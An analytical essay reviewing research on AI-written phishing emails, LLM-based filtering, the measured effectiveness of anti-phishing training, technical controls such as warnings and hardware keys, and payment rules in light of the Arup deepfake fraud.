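In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) point out that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer. The victim usually still has to type a password, open a file or approve a payment. Bethany and colleagues cite earlier research in which at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their login details. If that rate applied to the German experiment, 1,000 personalised emails would produce 100 clicks and about seven stolen passwords. The real number could be quite different, since a more convincing email may attract people who are more careful once they reach the fake page.

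Click rates don't measure losses. A stolen password may be useless if the account has phishing-resistant MFA, and a single diverted payment could cost millions. Some frauds don't need a click. The fake invoice from "northfeild-supplies" succeeds when the clerk changes the bank details, so a study that counts clicks would record it as a failure.

Click rates also leave out the emails that filters stop. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their server through, so their click rates apply only to messages that get past it. When they tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial filter and threat management system, it flagged only one. That result is alarming, but filters often have more evidence in real campaigns, such as a domain already seen in other attacks. At the university in Bethany's study, filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and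 missed 934, or about 5%.

An LLM can also filter phishing emails, though performance varies greatly by model. Heiding and colleagues asked two LLMs to rate how suspicious emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails. A filter that flags one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

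### How much real phishing AI writes

Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed "showed signs of AI use", but they don't explain how the analysts inferred this. An email carries no record of whether a person or an AI wrote it, so an analyst has to judge from the style, often with software. "Signs of AI use" could also mean anything from a message written entirely by AI to a single corrected sentence.

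Even a good model has trouble judging whether AI wrote an email. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude was less accurate at this than at judging whether an email was suspicious. It recognised emails written by GPT-3.5, an older model, more easily than those written by newer ones. If that pattern continues, estimates based on style will become less reliable as models improve.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected real phishing emails that offer a rough check on the 82.6% figure. They sampled messages reported from September 2023 onwards and, with the help of LLM judges, identified 3,937 as spear phishing. The judges rated only 51% of these as natural, fluent writing, compared with practically 100% of the emails LLMs had written for the study, which suggests that LLMs wrote at most about half of the real ones. The estimate is crude, because extracting text from an email can garble good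 prose, and the sample may be older than the one behind the 82.6% figure. Even so, the gap between the two results shows how much they depend on the sample and the method.

The same judges found personal details in 8.6% of the real emails, compared with 75% to 92% of the LLM-written ones. Many criminals in that sample evidently did not use the mass personalisation that the experiments tested, even though it costs only a few cents per email.

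Other evidence is weaker. Phishing incidents at the university in Bethany's study rose from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that LLMs may have caused the increase, but a 15% rise could have many causes. Chen and colleagues also cite more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved LLMs. This is almost certainly a severe undercount, because victims can report the use of AI only if they know about it. For comparison, the university in Bethany's study estimated that staff time spent on phishing incidents had cost it $4.8 million over two years.

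If the 82.6% figure is right, the weaker version of Grimes's prediction for 2026, that most attacks would be "AI-enabled", has already come true for phishing emails. The figure doesn't show that it has come true for hacking as a whole, since many attacks begin with a software flaw and involve no email. The stronger version, that bots would run most attacks, remains unproven by a count of AI-written emails, because a person may still have chosen the targets, sent the messages and used the stolen passwords.

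### Which warning signs still help

Bad spelling is still a reason for suspicion, since about half of the reported spear phishing in the Pourabbas Vafa sample read badly, but people can no longer trust an email because it is spelled well. They may also overlook obvious mistakes. In Heiding's experiment, 11 recipients got a version of the human experts' email in which a formatting error turned the last 25 words into a link several lines long. Eight of them clicked, and only one mentioned the error afterwards. The group was too small to show that the error made people more likely to click.

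Urgency is a poor guide too. Workers in Francia's survey described pressure or deadlines as making an email more convincing in 43 comments and less convincing in 39. The German university's staff reported feeling little pressure from the personalised emails, although only 19 people in the whole experiment completed the questionnaire.

The most useful signs of phishing in Francia's survey were the channel and the request. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because the worker would have expected a phone call or a Teams message instead of an email. Of 161 comments about the requested action, 123 were negative, and workers were particularly suspicious of requests for passwords or sensitive documents. An LLM can't easily fix either problem, because it may not know how a particular office shares documents, and the criminal eventually has to ask for something valuable. But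 these workers were looking for faults in emails they knew to be phishing, and a busy employee may not look as closely.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the German study's five authors work, recommends including personalised attacks in staff training. Employees could then learn not to be reassured when a stranger knows their job title and current project, since the stranger may have looked them up.

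Grimes's two-trait test looks for messages that are both unexpected and ask for something new. Better research on the recipient can weaken this test, though better prose doesn't. Many of the personalised emails at the German university were conference invitations, seminar announcements or offers to collaborate. An academic may not expect a particular invitation, but opening one from a stranger is routine, so the email has only one of the two traits and the test calls for no check. The workers in Francia's study likewise found requests convincing when they matched everyday tasks such as scheduling.

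None of these experiments tested the rule itself, but its weakness suggests applying it again after the click. Opening a conference invitation is normal, but a conference organiser has no reason to ask for a university password. A second check still wouldn't catch a shared document that leads to a copy of the university's login page, because signing in there is routine too, so the best remaining clue is the web address.

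## Field evidence on the defences the book recommends

Researchers have tested staff training in several large workplaces, and in the controlled trials it reduced clicks on phishing links only slightly or not at all. Technical controls have done better, although there is more evidence for email and logins than for phone calls and workplace chat. There seem to be no comparable trials of payment rules, so the best way to judge them is to follow a real fraud step by step.

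### KnowBe4's falling scores

KnowBe4 measures success with the phish-prone percentage, the share of users who click on, open or otherwise engage with a simulated phishing test. In the N2K CyberWire interview, Grimes said that about a third of a new customer's employees typically fail the first test, though sometimes 40% or 50% do. He said customers who train monthly and test monthly to weekly reduce the failure rate to between 1% and 3%.

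The company's published averages are similar. KnowBe4 (2026) reports a starting figure of 33.2% and an 87% fall after a year of training. A KnowBe4 press release (2026) gives a consistent final figure of 4.2%, but its headline reports a 79% fall, which would leave about 7%.

The scores probably did fall, but the data come from customer records, with no comparison group of similar employees who took the same tests without the training. Scores could also fall because employees learn what the tests look like, frequent clickers change jobs, or customers who lose interest leave before the one-year mark. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) drew on 67.7 million tests, which makes the averages precise but doesn't make up for the lack of a comparison group.

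The difficulty of the test emails matters even more. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, and published it in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In their untrained group, 31.0% of recipients clicked on an email about vacation policy and 1.6% clicked on one about an Outlook password. A company that used the first email in its initial test and the second in its final test would record a 95% fall in clicks without training anybody.

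Grimes told the podcast that KnowBe4's first test email misspells the company's name, and that IT staff expect nobody to click. If later tests are harder than this one, the scores understate the improvement. But a sloppy email on a tempting subject can still get many clicks, so it is hard to judge a test's difficulty from how the email looks.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, graded the difficulty of their test emails on a scale from NIST, the US standards agency. The scale combines the number of visible clues with how well the story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. A phish-prone percentage is a poor guide to how staff would handle a real attack unless it is reported with the difficulty of the test emails.

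Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives healthcare and pharmaceutical companies a starting average of 42.7%. At UC San Diego Health, only 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month. These employees had already taken an annual course, but the choice of email could easily account for much of the gap.

### Trials with an untrained group

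Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, ran the first very large trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021; presented in 2022) reports on 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance and transport company. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months, and only half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for one.

The half with training clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the half without it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page said that seeing it made them feel safe. False reassurance might therefore explain the result, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Employees could also close the page without reading it.

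Ho and colleagues got a slightly better result. They randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked got a training page. The pages offered either general advice or advice about that particular email, as plain text or as an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

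Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12% of the trained groups. The exact difference of 1.7 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance in groups this large, but it offers little protection. If a criminal sent one of these emails to 1,000 employees, training would reduce the clicks from about 138 to about 120, and a single stolen password may be enough to let the criminal in.

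One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who left it unfinished. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

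UC San Diego Health also gives all its employees an annual course, which KnowBe4 designed. Those who had taken it in the past month failed about as many tests as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Because everyone has to take the course, there was no untrained group to compare them with, so a benefit that lasted all year wouldn't show up. The result is consistent with Grimes's claim that training once a year is almost the same as none.

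Rozema and Davis tested mandatory training at an American financial technology company, so employees couldn't skip it by closing the page. About 6,000 people watched lectures, another 6,000 watched lectures and did exercises, and 462 had no training until later. Each person then got one test email. The click rate was 10.5% with training and 9.8% without. The paper's title overstates this result, because with only 462 untrained people the trial could have missed a benefit of about two percentage points, which is as large as the one in San Diego.

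Newer work suggests that the design of the training page matters. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing-test campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people.

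After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues still found that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report phishing largely removed this increase, while pages with a marked-up copy of the email made it slightly larger. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the analysis depends on statistical adjustment and is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

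In a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at Leiden University found that training significantly improves knowledge and attitudes but changes behaviour only minimally.

### Whether anyone tested Grimes's version

In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, the magazine SC Media asked Grimes about the San Diego trial. He replied that such studies never run training the way his employer, KnowBe4, recommends, and he acknowledged his bias as an employee. He recommends short monthly lessons for everyone and tests at least once a month.

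The closest match is *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed a programme at 20 European companies under one owner through 2024. More than 1,300 employees received roughly monthly tests, and anyone who failed had to finish a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But every employee was in the programme, so there was no comparison group, and the test emails varied widely, with failure rates from 0% to 36%. Most employees were also on leave in July and August, when fewer people read their email.

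| Study | Tests per employee | Training | Untrained group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 8 in 15 months | Optional page after a failed test | Yes | 16% more clicks |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 in about 10 months | Optional page after a failed test | Yes | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | 1 | One mandatory course | Yes, but small | No clear difference |
| Tóth and colleagues | Up to 10 in 12 months | Annual course, two staff sessions, mandatory course after a failed test | No | Successful attacks halved |

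Grimes is therefore partly right. San Diego's tests came close to his minimum frequency, but only the people who clicked got a lesson that month. The four studies are evidence against training people after they fail a test, but none of them tested his full programme, because none gave everyone a monthly lesson. KnowBe4 has 70,000 customers and could test it by delaying the lessons for a random group of employees, sending everyone the same tests, and publishing the difference in results.

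Grimes's emphasis on frequency has some support. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a follow-up to the Zurich trial, Lain (2024) concludes that training helps by regularly reminding employees of the threat, since they rarely read the lesson. Ho and colleagues add that trained employees in this follow-up did no better than those who had only received an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. A company might therefore get much of the benefit from a short monthly reminder, without buying the lessons.

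Grimes told SC Media that 4 in 10 companies have a data breach each year, while less than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had one in all their time as customers. Training can't explain the whole difference, even on his own figures. If social engineering causes 90% of breaches and training stopped all of those, 4% of customers would still have a breach each year. Either the two figures count breaches differently, or KnowBe4's customers differ from other companies in more than their training.

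He also argued that people need training because some attacks will always get past technical controls. Some do, so staff need help, but a company still has to find out whether training provides it.

### Employees as an early warning

Sophos notes that Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security has criticised the San Diego trial for counting only clicks. Training could be worth its cost if it led people to report attacks sooner, but Ho and colleagues didn't study whether it did.

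Employees' reports of phishing are valuable. In the Zurich trial, the company put a report button in its email program, and about 10% of the reports of each simulated email came within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely arrive within five minutes. Over the last five months of the trial, employees' reports led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns with 28,830 emails.

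The reports created little extra work for IT staff. About 68% were accurate, and an automatic system sorted them so well that staff had to check only 1.5 emails a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

It is doubtful that training increases reporting. Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained employees reported the test email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour, so the security team would have to remove the other copies quickly.

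A report button and a prompt reply may therefore do more for early detection than another lesson. Neither helps much when a criminal writes to just one person. If only the accounts clerk receives the fake invoice from "northfeild-supplies", no colleague can report it first.

### Warnings, filters and logins

The Zurich trial, in which training increased clicks, also tested a technical control on the same employees. Lain and colleagues put a short warning on the simulated emails for a third of the participants, a detailed warning for another third, and none for the rest. The short warning was a single sentence saying that the email looked suspicious. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning, a 64% reduction, and 1,289 for the detailed one.

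Warnings would probably be less effective in a real system. The company put these only on simulated phishing emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant the email was fake. A real system would also put warnings on some legitimate emails, and people might start to ignore them.

A warning also depends on the filter detecting something wrong. The German university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 AI-written emails, so a warning based on the same filter would almost never have appeared. Criminals can easily reword a message, so its wording is an unreliable signal. A warning that the recipient has never heard from this sender would still work, whoever wrote the email.

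UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The magazine calculates that even a 99.9% success rate could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails. That is about two a month for every three employees.

Some of those emails will lead to stolen passwords, and ordinary MFA often doesn't stop thieves from using them. In the Hacking Humans episode with Grimes, host Dave Bittner described LabHost, a subscription service that rented ready-made phishing sites to about 10,000 users. Its control panel let them manage attacks in real time and could evidently get around MFA. The service had stolen more than a million passwords by the time police shut it down in April 2024.

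Phishing-resistant MFA, which works only on the genuine website, did much better in a real attack, though the evidence is one company's experience. Rozema and Davis cite campaigns in 2022 and 2023 by a group known as Scattered Spider, which broke into 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. The internet company Cloudflare was one of the targets in July 2022. By its own account, three employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers still couldn't get in because every employee logged in with a hardware key.

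Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation with a limited budget would probably get more from technical measures such as hardware keys and password managers than from training. Grimes recommends both hardware keys and password managers, but Grimes's 2024 post lists them among a dozen technical controls without ranking them, so it doesn't help a reader who can afford only two or three decide which to choose.

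### Calls and workplace chat

The evidence is thinnest for attacks by phone and text message, which are growing. All the training studies above used email, so they can't show whether learning to spot a fake email helps an employee recognise a fake phone call. The report button and the warnings were also features of an email program, so neither would have caught the attack on Cloudflare, which came by text message.

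Criminals also combine channels. In 2024, Microsoft described a group that flooded an employee's inbox with junk mail, then posed as the IT help desk on Teams and offered to fix the problem. The victim was expecting help by then, so the contact seemed less suspicious. A company can block Teams messages from outsiders, or allow them only from approved partners, and neither measure depends on anyone spotting the trick. It can't block phone calls from strangers in the same way, so rules about what staff may do during a call matter more.

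### The Arup fraud and the payment rules

The best-known test of such rules is the fraud Grimes mentioned on the podcast. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police made the case public in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

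Grimes said that with the right policies, "that just can't happen". He had in mind a rule that every payment needs a proper invoice and checks by the accounts department, and that anyone who ignores this gets fired. Several rules could have stopped the fraud, but each could also have failed:

| Step | Rule | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Staff report any request for a secret payment | The employee decides to wait, and the video call removes the doubt |
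| The video call ends | The employee phones the financial officer on a number from the company directory | The employee thinks the video call was the check |
| The first transfer | A second person, who wasn't on the call, must approve it | The second person trusts the first, or the criminals invite both to the call |
| The other 14 transfers | The firm limits or delays payments to new accounts | A manager lifts the limit for an urgent deal |

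The invoice rule Grimes mentioned is weaker than any of these because criminals can forge invoices. A secret deal, such as buying another company, also might not have an ordinary invoice.

Calling the financial officer would have been the cheapest protection, provided that the employee placed the call. Grimes advises people to verify a strange request by a method they trust more, and in January 2024 many would have trusted a video call more than an email. But in this case the criminals had arranged the video call. A safe rule has to require staff to start the check themselves, using contact details they already had. It also has to cover secret requests from senior management, because secrecy gives an employee a reason not to call anyone.

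The threat of dismissal could lead an employee to refuse an improper payment, or to make it because the person asking appears to be one of the most senior people in the firm. It could also discourage someone from owning up after the first transfer. The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so stopping after one would have prevented more than 90% of an average-sized loss.

Public accounts don't specify which approvals Arup required, so the employee may have broken a good rule or followed a bad one. Grimes's 2024 post wouldn't have helped a firm write a better rule, because its section on policies doesn't mention payments, though KnowBe4's guide does recommend calling back. A company can also set its online banking to hold large payments until a second person logs in separately to approve them. This makes the second approval harder to skip and prevents one deceived employee from sending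 the money alone.
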